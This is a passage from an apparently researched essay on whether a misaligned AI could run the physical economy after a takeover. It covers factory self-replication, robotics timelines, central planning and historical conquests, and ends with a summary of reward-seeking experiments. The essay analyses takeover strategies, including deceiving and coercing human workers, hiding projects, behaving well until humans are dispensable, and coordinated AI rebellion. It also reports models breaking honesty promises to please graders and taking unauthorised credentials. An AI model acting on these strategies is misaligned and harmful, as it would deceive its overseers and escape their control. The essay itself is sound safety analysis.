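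NASA followed this up with a ten-week study in the summer of 1980. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) presents the resulting design for a 100-ton "seed" factory that could double itself in a year using lunar soil and sunlight. The central problem was *closure*, the share of its own parts that a self-copying industrial system can make. Engineers test for closure by imagining the whole factory taken apart and checking whether it could make each piece. The factory also has to supply its own energy, control its own operations, and make enough of each part fast enough.

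Every gap the engineers find requires a new machine, which has parts of its own. According to Freitas and Gilbreath, the list of parts stays finite if each kind of part requires, on average, less than one new kind that the factory doesn't already make. For example, if a factory starts with 1,000 kinds of part and each requires 0.8 new kinds on average, the list grows to 1,000 + 800 + 640 and so on, which adds up to 5,000. At 0.95 new kinds the total is 20,000, and at one or more the list never ends.

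Closure is certainly possible, because the people and machines in the world's industry already make every machine there is. But according to the study, the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy "remains unknown", and this still seems to be true.

Partial closure is much easier. Earlier studies of space manufacturing had concluded that 90–96% closure was achievable for particular products. The remainder included microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. The engineers called these items "vitamins", after the nutrients that a body needs in small amounts but can't make.

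A factory needs much more lunar soil to achieve the last few per cent of closure. The NASA team calculated how many kilograms of soil it would have to process for each kilogram of useful product. For all three material mixes they tried, between 2 and 14 kilograms gave more than 90% closure. Full closure took 2,984 kilograms for a factory that used the 84 elements of American industry, but only 45 for one designed around 18 elements. *Are self replicating machines feasible* (Alex Ellery, 2016) also argues that the only way to reach closure is to use as few kinds of material, part and manufacturing process as possible.

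An AI on Earth would have better ores than the Moon's, along with air, water and a planet full of finished goods. Salvaged goods would serve as its "vitamins", the parts a self-copying system needs but can't make. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) describes a design in which a single probe carries enough vitamins for 3,000 self-copying machines, which make everything else from the asteroid. The system has full closure, meaning it needs no further imports, until the vitamins run out. The same would be true of an AI that relied on salvage.

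### Why electronics come last

Engineers repeatedly plan to make the metal parts on site and bring the electronics from Earth. Borgue and Hein conclude in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) that a spacecraft could in theory copy all of its systems. But they would still send the circuitry and optics from Earth, because the machines that make them are too large and complex for the probe to reproduce. The asteroid design avoids most electronics by using mechanical controls that 18th- and 19th-century methods could produce. These controls can repeat a simple task but can't run a modern AI, so an AI would still need electronics to keep itself running.

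Electronics are hard to make because they need extremely pure materials and very fine tolerances, and because even a tiny chip requires a whole industry of machines, many of which contain chips themselves. Measuring closure by weight is therefore misleading. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes a first set of machines to send to the Moon, and electronics make up only about 5% of their total mass. A system that made everything else would be 95% closed by weight but unable to build a single working robot.

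Metzger and colleagues, who worked at NASA's Kennedy Space Center, planned to reach full closure in stages. The first machines would build cruder ones, two and a half times as heavy because the local alloys would be poor. Later generations would improve and make 90% of the electronics, then 95%, 99% and finally all of them. They would make circuit boards well before chips, and chips only after robots had built a clean laboratory and lithography machines.

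The plan has to reach 100% because the lunar industry would grow exponentially. If it never made its own chips, its need for imported ones would grow just as fast, and within a few decades even these tiny parts would cost too much to launch. Salvaging processors has the same problem. Suppose an AI could collect a billion usable processors and each robot needed ten. A population of one million robots that doubled every year would use them all up in under seven years, and another billion would last only one more year. An AI that kept its robot population small and stable could use the same stock for much longer.

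Metzger and colleagues expected robots to become able to build lithography machines as easily as human workers do. This is the plan's hardest assumption, and nobody has tested it. NASA never funded even the simpler experiments that the 1980 team proposed. Freitas and Merkle write that in those experiments a robot would first assemble a copy of itself from large ready-made pieces, such as arm joints and circuit cards, then work from smaller components, such as motors and individual chips, and finally build the machines that make the components. Byrnes's two robots would start at about the stage of assembling ready-made components, so most of the work would remain even after they had shown they could build a third robot.

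Robots have helped make robots in factories for decades. In 1980 the Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc announced a plant that would need about 100 supervisors in its first year and 200 after five years of growth. Freitas and Zachary (1981) report that this was less than a tenth of the usual workforce for the same output. To replace the human workforce, an AI would also have to do without these remaining workers and the people at every supplier, which is a different and harder problem.

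### Cotra and Lee on how long it will take

Cotra and Lee disagree widely about when companies and AI systems might make AI self-sufficient, assuming they keep trying. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within 10 years, while Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Lee bases his estimate largely on how simpler robots have fallen short of people's expectations, including his own. Six years before the debate, he went to a university campus to see Starship's delivery robots, which are boxes on wheels that bring people lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they might soon be everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though expanding their use required no major invention. Lee suspects the causes are repairs, the human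 help the robots need, and thin profits.

Self-driving cars also took longer than Lee expected. He says that Waymo's software handled 99% of situations correctly about ten years ago, and that nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. After somebody builds a humanoid robot with all the important abilities of a person, he expects another 10 to 20 years before there are 100 million to a billion that are cheap and easy to repair.

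These examples are good evidence about businesses, but weaker evidence about an AI that has taken over. Starship's robots have to make a profit and Waymo needs permission from regulators, but an AI in charge of a country could run robots without profit or permission. However, an AI without people would need more reliable robots than a company does, because it couldn't send a technician when one got stuck.

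Cotra asked whether extrapolating would be right if everybody agreed that a robot's body was good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee agreed that falling costs are predictable once mass production has started, but said repairs are a separate problem. If a motor in the elbow wears out after a week, making more robots doesn't solve that. This fits the calculation above, in which building robots faster doesn't help if they fail before they can build their own replacements.

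Lee also worries more than Cotra does about robot hands. The moderator, Clara Collier, mentioned an argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that robots don't yet have the sensors to record what a skilled hand feels, so there is little data to train them on. Others reply that robots can use different sensors, just as self-driving cars add radar and laser scanners to their cameras. Cotra wants to know whether someone with $100 million could simply build a great hand.

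The best evidence for Cotra's view comes from people who work without good hands. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers worked by a cable, with no sense of touch. Operators have also handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. So a good mind can do a lot with a crude gripper. But an amputee often has another hand, and both groups work with tools and parts that other people made. Lee himself conceded that many cheap, reliable robots with poor hands might be enough if somebody redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

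Collier raised a harder version of the tacit knowledge problem. Companies have good reason to train AI on chipmaking, but the industry also depends on thousands of obscure components, and nobody has much reason to automate the work behind each one separately. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle this work, much as language models learned to code, write essays and converse at about the same time from broad training. The comparison is reasonable, but language models could learn from a vast existing store of text, and there is no similar record of people doing physical work such as repairing pumps.

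Cotra and Lee mostly agree on what would change their minds. Both would track the number of humanoid robots and the quality of their hands, and Lee would especially track their cost and ease of repair. If robotics advances rapidly but companies build few humanoids, Lee will take it as a sign that people are still essential for the last 1–5% of most jobs. Cotra would count any automation that takes over more of the work.

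### How fast an automated economy could grow

Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), estimated how fast an economy could grow if Cotra is right and machines can do every job. He used the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The tables show, for example, how much electricity and ore go into aluminium, and how much aluminium goes into aircraft. The mathematics for calculating the fastest possible growth of such a system goes back to von Neumann.

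Binder found that a fully automated economy using the methods of 2017 could double its output about once a year, or in well under two years if he allowed for construction delays. Assuming that the robots and computers cost ten times as much hardly changed the result, because they are a small part of what the economy would produce.

The speed comes mainly from reinvestment. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that $100 worth of machines and buildings produces $80 of new goods a year, and $10 worth wears out. If people consume four-fifths of the new goods, which is roughly the share Binder gives for today's economy, the remaining $16 covers the wear and leaves growth of 6% a year. The economy then doubles in about 12 years. If all the new goods are reinvested, growth is 70% a year and the economy doubles in 16 months. People can't do this now because they would have nobody to staff the extra factories,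 but robots could staff them.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reach a similar figure in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They expect three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and robot factories copy themselves about once a year. Eventually, very small machines that build things atom by atom might copy themselves in days or weeks. In a later conversation, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling every week and the limits natural resources would set.

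The yearly figure is plausible as a calculation, and two independent estimates came out close together. But both start from AI that can already do all human work, so they can't be used to predict when that will happen. They also assume an intact economy with all its mines, factories and trade routes. Binder's own model of the transition is slower, with electricity generation taking about four years to double the first time and two years the second. Robot production would rise from almost none to tens of millions a year within a few years. None of these estimates applies to an AI that has only two robots and a car park full of wrecked vehicles.

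A large industrial boom could happen years before AI could survive without people. Binder argues that if people must still do one task in 20, this would hardly limit growth, because workers who had lost their other tasks could move to the remaining ones. Production could then grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. But if an AI killed everyone, nobody would do those remaining tasks, and even an economy 20 times the size of today's would stop.

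### People as the workforce

In Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, the AI already has a workforce of several billion people, who can repair almost anything and, unlike robots, don't need precision reducers. An AI that rents computers and pays its bills has people working for it today, including power station operators, who don't need to know whose program they keep running. While the economy works, an AI with money can buy most of what it needs like any other customer.

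Byrnes told his critic that he expected a superintelligence to earn or steal a great deal of money within days or weeks, break into most of the world's computers, and then hire, bribe, persuade, threaten or trick people into doing what it wanted. The critic thought an AI was more likely to take over existing industry than to replace it. The critic's model for a takeover was Stalin, who waited a long time and gained control of a state others had built.

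Hiring people works best for small, ordinary jobs. It is harder for unusual projects, such as building the AI its own chip factory. Banks, suppliers and governments will ask who owns the factory, so the AI needs human fronts, who may cheat it or reveal its involvement. Money is also useful only while there is something to buy, so an AI that caused a collapse would destroy its own means of paying people.

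Deception also gets harder at scale. Workers in a long supply chain seldom know what their product is for, so the AI would not need to lie to most of them. But it would have to keep the secret from everybody who might work it out. If 1,000 people each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of noticing something and reporting it, the chance that nobody does is about 37% after one year and less than 1% after five. A real AI might improve these odds by dividing up the work, but a project lasting many years would have to be very well hidden.

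An AI could coerce workers openly, but it would need someone or something to enforce its threats. If it had no armed robots or loyal soldiers, it would have to rely on people who might change sides. Frightened workers can also do their jobs badly on purpose. In a chip factory, a little contamination can ruin a batch and look just like an ordinary fault. The AI would need to closely watch its most skilled workers, who are also the best able to fool it.

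Cotra asked Lee about an arrangement in which millions of robots do most of the work and a thousand unskilled people with cameras and earpieces do the rest. Lee thought an AI could run a society through people wearing earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, but it would need more than a thousand. If a thousand were enough, he said, the AI could instead use robots that broke down every week and keep repairing them. He also hoped that people wouldn't tolerate the arrangement. Earpieces would help most with simple work. An AI can tell a novice where to put a weld, but the novice will weld badly without practice.

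*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes how an AI might move from human workers to machines. The AI would gain power in one country through human figureheads, build up a robot workforce there, and only then turn on everyone else.

This order of events makes more sense than killing the workforce first, but the timetable looks much too short. The essay calls chip factories the main difficulty and suggests that building the robot industry might take about a year. Denain and Rivière found that even a robot factory, which is far simpler than a chip factory, takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. In the essay's scenario, the robot industry also grows to about the size of the world economy while staying hidden, which the essay says could be difficult. If other countries noticed, they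 would have strong reasons to attack before it was finished.

An AI might not have to hide anything if it let companies automate the work for profit and behaved well until no human worker was essential. Byrnes's critic thought this more likely than a sudden attack and found it somewhat reassuring, because a slow process gives people time to catch a misaligned system. But people would have to recognise that the system was misaligned while it was still behaving well.

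### Biology and nanotechnology

Living things achieved closure billions of years ago. A bacterium makes all its own parts and, consistent with Ellery's advice, builds nearly all its proteins from the same 20 amino acids. Some people therefore expect an AI to skip conventional robots and develop tiny machines, biological or artificial, that copy themselves from common materials. Such machines could in principle grow quickly and quietly, and they would need no chip factories. Byrnes thinks the existence of brains also shows that an AI could eventually grow brain-like computers in vats, from little more than plants and oxygen.

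A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* suggested starting with something like fruit flies, which can double their total mass every one to three days. The small creatures would multiply and then combine into large "biorobots" through a process like metamorphosis. The biorobots would build ordinary mines and factories without a worldwide supply chain.

Flies can double in mass every two days, but only if they have enough food. At that rate, a single gram of flies would become a million tons in 80 days, and long before then something would have to be producing food on the same scale. Metamorphosis rebuilds the body of one insect, which is far short of combining thousands of insects into a machine that can dig a mine. Living cells show that self-copying machines are physically possible, but not that an AI could design useful new ones soon.

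Cotra treats this route as a second way AI could become self-sufficient, perhaps before robots are good enough, and finds it hard to argue that its probability is very low. Lee doesn't rule it out, but compares it to building an artificial bird. Aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects, but engineers are nowhere close to making a machine that has a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch. He thinks the necessary technology could take decades to develop.

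They disagree mainly about how far intelligence can replace experiments. A very capable AI could choose better experiments and learn more from each one, but it would still have to wait for cells to grow and chemicals to react. Byrnes's critic expected any technology that removed the need for supply chains to take at least a year of real-world testing. Somebody would also have to do the testing. Cotra imagines AI systems in a data centre directing both people and robots in a laboratory, so even this route might begin with human workers, though perhaps only enough to staff a laboratory.

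## Economics and history: running a large economy from one centre

An AI with all the robots it needed would still have to decide what each one should do, and revise those decisions as machines broke, mines ran out and deliveries failed to arrive. Economists argued for decades about how hard this is when they asked whether a socialist government could run a country's whole economy from one office.

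### Scattered knowledge

The economist Ludwig von Mises started the debate over central planning in 1920 by arguing that if the state owned every factory and machine, nobody would buy or sell them, so they would have no meaningful prices. Without those prices, planners couldn't tell which way of making something wasted the least. According to Econlib's *Oskar Ryszard Lange*, the Polish economist Oskar Lange joined the debate in 1936 and proposed that a central board set the prices.

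Lange suggested that the planning board start with random prices and correct them by trial and error. The Mises Institute's *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* explains that managers would treat these prices as fixed and plan much as private entrepreneurs do. The board would only have to know which goods were scarce, not how to make them. It would raise the price of copper if copper ran short and lower it if copper piled up.

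In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek made the best-known case against central planning. He argued that no single mind ever has all the facts a planner needs, because they are scattered among millions of people. One person knows that a ship is leaving half empty, and another that a machine is idle. Statistics leave out such facts because statisticians lump together things that differ in quality or location. The facts also go out of date quickly, and Hayek wrote that "economic problems arise always and only in consequence of change".

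Hayek proposed leaving decisions to the "man on the spot", who would learn what he needed to know about the rest of the economy from prices. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and thousands of firms use less of it, although hardly any of them know why. Lange's board would also send out prices, but it would have to notice each shortage and correct the price before conditions changed again.

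Some of this argument depends on human limitations. A foreman can't send everything he knows to the capital, but a robot could upload everything its cameras record, and an AI could read reports from every factory at once. The AI still wouldn't know about a worn bearing if no sensor measured it. Hayek's point about change also applies especially strongly to an AI that has just killed everyone, because every production method that relied on human labour would stop working at once.

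### How Soviet planners balanced the books

The Soviet Union tried to run a large economy with very little help from prices. For each important product, its planners drew up a balance sheet with the supply from factories, stocks and imports on one side and everyone who needed the product on the other. If supply fell short, the planners ordered more output or cut somebody's allocation.

Each correction upset other balances. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a ton of steel takes half a ton of coal to make, and a ton of coal takes 0.4 tons of steel for mining equipment. A plan to deliver 100 tons of steel needs 50 tons of coal, which needs another 20 tons of steel, which needs 10 more tons of coal, and so on. The totals settle at 125 tons of steel and 62.5 tons of coal. If planners stopped at 100 and 50, the mines would use 20 tons of the steel, leaving only 80 to deliver. *Optimizing things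 in the USSR* describes the manual system as "kind of a trainwreck". Planners had thousands of products to balance and only paper and adding machines, so they couldn't repeat the corrections often enough.

Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2014) discusses *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's novel about the Soviet economists who hoped computers would fix central planning. Managers had strong incentives to meet their targets, including bonuses, promotion and, in earlier years, fear for their lives. A manager judged on quantity would rather make ten million defective items than 9,999,999 excellent ones. But the review treats allocation as the main problem, because a good factory is useless if its materials don't arrive.

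The Soviet economy was wasteful, but it kept power stations and railways running for about 70 years, and built nuclear weapons and spacecraft. An AI that had removed its rivals could tolerate a lot of waste as long as it could maintain its machines. So Soviet history is much better evidence that central planning makes a country poor than that it would make an AI collapse. But Soviet planners had millions of workers who could improvise when the plan failed, by borrowing a part or trading favours with another factory.

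### Shalizi's thousand years

The economists in *Red Plenty* based their hopes on linear programming, a method for finding the best plan when costs and resource use rise in proportion to output. The planner lists the variables, such as how many coats to make in each town, and the constraints, such as how much wool there is. A program then searches for the amounts that produce the most value within the constraints. *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, works out how long this search would take for a whole country.

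Shalizi started from the economist Alec Nove's report that the Soviet Union had 12 million distinct products in 1983, down to particular ball bearings and sizes of brown shoe. In 2012 a desktop computer with good commercial software could solve a problem with about that many variables in a few minutes. Shalizi generously assumed that this would soon take one second.

But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow, so the plan needs a separate variable for each product in each place. With 1,000 places, which Shalizi thought very conservative, there are 12 billion variables. For the best general methods of the time, the guaranteed number of steps was proportional to

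(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε)

where n is the number of variables, m is the number of constraints and ε is the error the planner will accept. If m grows along with n, the cost grows as n^3.5. A problem 1,000 times larger then takes 1,000^3.5, or about 30 billion, times as long. One second becomes 30 billion seconds, which is roughly 1,000 years for a single plan.

Accepting a less accurate plan barely reduces the computing time, which depends on the allowed error only through a logarithm. Calculating only the best prices and letting firms do the rest is as hard as calculating the best plan. Shalizi expected chips to take about another half century to become the required 30 billion times faster.

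It took much less time than that, mainly because programmers changed the method. Mathematicians have also found theoretical methods that solve linear programs in about the time it takes to multiply two large tables of numbers. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) proves that, for n-by-n tables, this time grows no faster than n^2.25. At that rate, Shalizi's 1,000 years would shrink to about two months. But these methods have large overheads, and the practical gains came from a cruder one.

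The newer programs keep a trial plan and a trial set of prices. They shift the plan toward whatever looks worthwhile at those prices, raise the price of anything the plan uses too much of, and repeat. This closely resembles Lange's trial and error, but it happens inside a computer, so wrong prices don't cause real shortages along the way. The work in each round grows only in proportion to the number of links between variables and constraints, and GPUs handle it well.

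*PDLP* (Applegate, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) used this approach on one large server to solve a problem with 1.18 billion variables, a step in finding the shortest route through 100 million stars. *D-PDLP* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divided problems among eight GPUs. *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale* (Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck, 2026) used up to 76 GPUs, most of them several years old, and handled problems larger than Shalizi's national plan.

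| Calculation | Variables | Time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shalizi's projection | 12–13 billion | About 1,000 years | Desktop computer, somewhat faster than in 2012 |
| Applegate and colleagues | 1.18 billion | 21 hours | One 32-core server |
| Li and colleagues | About 127 million | 8–29 minutes | 8 GPUs |
| Deza and colleagues, same star problem | 1.18 billion | 10 minutes | 8 GPUs |
| Deza and colleagues, largest problem | 13.6 billion | 32 minutes | 76 GPUs |

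The last result is less impressive than it looks because the problem, an artificial supply network with 34 commodities, had only about 2 million constraints. A national plan needs at least 12 billion, one for every product in every place. Problems can also be hard for reasons other than size. Deza and colleagues failed to solve a problem about locating heat sources that had just 31.6 million variables.

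A more realistic estimate can start from the larger problem that took longest to solve, a model fitted to records of ad clicks. It had 3.4 billion links, needed 74,600 rounds and took about ten hours on eight GPUs. If each of the 12 billion variables in a national plan had 20 links, the plan would have 240 billion links. If it needed the same number of rounds and the work divided perfectly, about 560 such GPUs could finish it in ten hours. In practice, GPUs lose time exchanging results, but even if this made the calculation ten times slower, the plan would be ready in about four days. An AI that controlled one large data centre could spare the computing power.

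The new methods are also less accurate, and small errors can matter. Applegate and colleagues describe a test problem that schedules Ireland's power stations. A rival program of the same general type stopped after 40 seconds with an answer that broke the constraints only slightly, but its total cost was more than 13% too low. A planner who trusted it would have expected the stations to supply electricity at a cost they couldn't achieve. Applegate and colleagues added a step that repairs such violations, and they expect older methods to remain necessary for some problems.

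### What faster computers don't solve

Shalizi raised several objections unrelated to speed. One is that planners have to decide what they want. A program can't choose between making towels and diapers until somebody says how many towels a diaper is worth, and citizens disagree about that. A misaligned AI might escape this problem because it would have no voters to satisfy. If it only wanted as many working computers as possible, for example, it could value steel and copper by how much each contributed to that goal.

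Fixed costs are a harder problem. Linear programming assumes that any production process can be run at half scale, but half a chip factory makes no chips. No general method finds the best plan quickly when there are many such all-or-nothing choices. Planners can still find a tolerable plan, which may be enough for survival. Fixed costs are also a problem for markets, where they tend to produce monopolies.

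Someone would also have to measure each of the 240 billion links in the hypothetical plan above and keep the measurements up to date. *Optimizing things in the USSR* mentions a Soviet researcher who complained of spending 90% of the time cleaning data and 10% modelling. Managers also lied to the planners about what their factories could do, and Shalizi knew of no good mathematical remedy. Replacing the managers with AI systems might not help, because a system that has learned to please its graders could exaggerate its output as Soviet managers did.

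Finally, every plan needs changes, so the planner needs a way to learn what went wrong. In a market, unsold goods and empty shelves show this without anyone having to ask. An AI could monitor stocks directly, and it would have fewer preferences to predict if it had no human customers. It would still have to act on the information quickly at thousands of sites.

### Planning less

An AI could leave most decisions to its own copies. Hayek pointed out that even a single mind that knew everything would have to attach a number to each scarce resource, because it couldn't reconsider the whole economy every time something changed. Copies at each mine and factory could bargain over these numbers using what they saw locally. Shalizi noted that if planners divide the calculation among many computers, each computer comes to resemble a firm, and the mismatches between them resemble a market. Such a market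 might suit an AI even if it was too disorderly for a socialist to count as planning.

The AI also wouldn't have to invent its own market at the start, because it could use the existing financial system. A commenter on *central planning is intractable*, a LessWrong discussion of Shalizi's essay, thought it "phenomenally unlikely" that piggybacking on our financial system would be the best thing an AI could do. That may be right in the long run, but for an AI that has only just taken power, it matters more that the existing system already works.

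The AI could also plan for fewer products, since it has no use for most of the 12 million unless it keeps a large human workforce. If it needed 1% of them at 100 sites, the plan would have 12 million variables, which Shalizi's desktop computer could already handle in minutes. In *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, a reply to critics, Shalizi (2012) agreed that planning works when the planners have good data, a clear objective and a limited problem.

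In that reply, Shalizi also responds to Paul Cockshott, a computer scientist who had claimed that central planning was easy to compute. Shalizi argues that Cockshott had solved a different problem. Cockshott's program takes a list of goods to produce, with one fixed way of making each, and adds up the materials required. This is the steel and coal calculation above, and a computer can do it very quickly even for billions of entries. The program doesn't choose what to make or how to make it, which is the hard part of planning.

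The criticism is fair for a government that wants its citizens to prosper. An AI that wanted only to keep going could copy the methods factories used before the takeover and avoid most of those choices. It would have difficulty when a supplier disappeared and it had to find a substitute. Hayek observed that even a large automated plant depends on being able to buy many things nobody planned for, such as tiles for its roof. The 1% of products that an AI needs would be hard to identify in advance, and it might discover some of them only when it ran out.

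### Ruling through people who know the work

Conquerors have seldom run a country's economy themselves. In 1757 the English East India Company, a trading firm, defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey with about 3,000 soldiers, most of them Indian, against an army of perhaps 50,000. The Company had made a secret deal with one of the opposing commanders, who kept his troops out of the fight. In 1765 it acquired the right to collect Bengal's taxes, and at first it left the collecting to the Indian officials already doing it. A small group of outsiders had gained control of a rich region with many millions of people without knowing how to run it.

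The Company then ran Bengal badly. The rains failed, and famine killed a large part of the population in 1769 and 1770. Contemporaries put the toll at a third, though some historians think it was far lower. The Company went on collecting taxes, and Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, reported that it took in more in 1771 than before the famine. Its employees made private fortunes. The Company itself soon needed a large loan from the British government, but it ruled for almost another century.

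Bengal's history supports both sides of the argument about AI. As the 2022 commenter expected, winning power took far less knowledge than governing well. But the Company's bad government killed its subjects without ending its rule, and an AI that valued its workers only for their labour might do the same kind of damage. The Company could also borrow from London when it needed rescuing, whereas an AI that controlled the whole world would have nobody to borrow from.

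American-led forces took Baghdad in about three weeks in 2003, but Iraq's administration broke down almost immediately. Looters stripped government ministries, and in May the occupation authority dismissed tens of thousands of members of the ruling party from public jobs and dissolved the army. Many of these people knew how the country worked, and others had weapons and no pay. An insurgency followed, and sabotage of power lines and pipelines contributed to years of electricity shortages.

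The lesson for an AI is to keep the officials, at least until it can replace them, and a capable planner could learn this from a history book. However, officials obey a new ruler partly because they expect to have a future under it, and the Company and the Americans both had soldiers to enforce their orders. Bengal's tax collectors could also keep doing a familiar job, whereas an AI that wanted the economy to produce robots instead of food and cars would have to give orders that many officials had never carried out and might not want to.

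### AI that already runs the factories

In all of these cases, a newcomer takes over an economy that other people run. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk at an AI safety workshop, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a different route to catastrophe, which he considers the most likely. In his scenario, AI systems already design and run factories, warehouses and data centres before anything goes wrong. They write most code, make most trades and would do much of the fighting in a war. Few people understand the details, so companies train the systems on results and use other AI systems to watch for bad behaviour.

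In that world, the systems running the data centres before an AI takeover would still be running them afterwards, with the same local knowledge, so the takeover would not create a new management problem. Companies seeking profit would already have closed most of the gap that the 2022 commenter saw between taking over the world and running it.

Christiano puts the probability of this scenario in the tens of per cent and sets it in the future. When he gave the talk, he thought people would probably be fine even if every deep learning system turned on them at once. AI has spread a good deal since then, and companies now test whether it can run small businesses and work in large teams. But the systems would still depend on technicians to repair the machines, so his scenario answers the objection about planning better than the one about physical labour.

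If one system misbehaves, the others can stop it or warn people, so a takeover needs many systems to misbehave at about the same time.

Christiano compares this to a revolt or a coup. Each system behaves well as long as it expects the others to stay loyal, because it would lose by rebelling alone, but it has reason to rebel if it expects the others to join in. A shock such as a war could move the systems from loyalty to rebellion by making it harder for people to respond. A run of smaller failures could do the same, because each system that breaks away makes success look more likely to the rest.

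Whether a rebellion among AI systems would spread could be very hard to predict. Suppose there are 100 systems. The first will rebel alone, the second will rebel once one other has, the third once two others have, and so on. All 100 end up rebelling. If only the second system is changed, so that it waits for two others, the first rebels and no others follow. The two groups would look almost the same to anyone who examined them beforehand. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used a similar example to explain why nearly identical crowds can behave so differently.

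Christiano thinks a small revolt is likely to come first, and serve as a warning, if the systems want something immediate, such as control of one computer for 30 seconds. But if developers respond by training the systems never to repeat the failures they caught, the systems may learn to behave, or they may learn to wait until they can revolt on a scale too large for anyone to correct.

### Whether copies would stay on the same side

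An AI could solve much of the planning problem by using many copies of itself, but the copies could come into conflict with each other. Unlike human conspirators, copies of one model start with identical goals and can predict each other well, because each knows how it would react in the other's place. Identical software also tends to fail in the same way at the same time. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers within hours. Similarly, if one copy decided it was time to rebel, others that saw the same evidence would probably agree.

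However, systems with identical goals don't always have shared interests. Two copies that both want the world to contain more paper clips can work together, since neither cares which of them makes the clips. Two copies that each want a high score for themselves are more like two people competing for one job. They might cooperate to seize the computers that record their scores, but afterwards each would have a reason to take resources from the other. So the reward-seeking that makes a takeover attractive to a single system could also make it harder for the victors to keep cooperating, unless there was plenty of reward for all of them.

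The copies' goals may also diverge. Hayek's "man on the spot" is valuable because he learns things that nobody else knows. If a copy at a mine learns by changing its own internal settings, its goals could change too, and after a few years it might care more about the mine than about the plan. The East India Company had this problem with employees who were months away by sea. An AI could guard against it by having copies keep written notes instead of retraining themselves, and by regularly replacing them from a master version. It could check in seconds whether a copy's settings had changed. But notes may be a poor substitute for practice in skilled work, and a copy with unchanged settings can still behave differently after reading different notes.

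Successors are a bigger problem than copies. An AI that wants to build a more capable version of itself has to make sure the new system shares its goals, which is the problem its own makers failed to solve. If it recognised this, it might put off improving itself, and some forecasts of very fast growth after a takeover would then be too high. It could still survive, because it would need only new hardware to run the same model. But if several AI systems were competing, the cautious ones might lose to those that took the risk.

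These arguments rest on incentives and human behaviour, neither of which is a very good guide to trained models. Human soldiers and officials have families, memories and loyalties from before they took the job, while copies of a model share whatever training gave them. Christiano expects that if these dangers are real, researchers will probably be able to demonstrate them in the laboratory first.

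## Experiments: what trained models seek and what they can run

Some of the laboratory demonstrations that Christiano expected now exist. Researchers have found that reinforcement learning can make a model give more weight to its grader than to its developers, and developers have reported models that took computing power and credentials nobody had given them. Other experiments measure what models can run, from a vending machine to a team of a thousand agents. Nobody has tested a takeover as a whole, so the evidence covers only parts of one, and several of the best-known results come from models now far behind the leading ones.

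### Siding with the grader

A reward-seeking model and a model that tries to do what its makers want behave the same way as long as the grader rewards the right things. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from Apollo Research and OpenAI told the two apart by changing what a model believed about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changed. They also presented the work on OpenAI's alignment blog as *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*.

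The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented news articles, memos and academic papers. In one copy's documents, for example, OpenAI's grader might give higher marks to code with double quotation marks, while users preferred single ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The choice of quotation marks doesn't affect how a program runs, so if each copy uses the style its documents attribute to the grader, it is following the grader rather than the users. The documents never described an AI obeying anybody, so the copies had no such behaviour to imitate.

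The team conveyed the grader's preference through documents because a capable model may recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test and do what it thinks the testers hope to see. They found examples of models doing so. The documents also had to describe two parties who wanted different things. In early trials they described only one party's wishes, and models assumed that the others agreed. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain style, concluded that the leadership must want to comply, and used that style.

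To check the test, the team trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the test correctly identified whom each version was trying to please. The team then applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader over users and leadership. When the documents set users, leadership and European law against each other, the results changed much less over the run, so the training seems to have made the model more sensitive to the grader in particular.

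A further test was about honesty. The model had promised a supervisor to be honest, and could complete a coding task only by breaking the promise. This is how often it did so:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Believing that the grader wanted the task finished multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late version.

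The late version already broke its promise in roughly 87% of cases before it read any documents. Reading that the grader rewards finished tasks therefore didn't make it less honest, but reading that the grader rewards honesty made it much more honest. This is fairly encouraging for a developer whose graders reward honesty and whose model knows it, but worrying for anyone who relies on the model's honesty when it expects no grader or a careless one.

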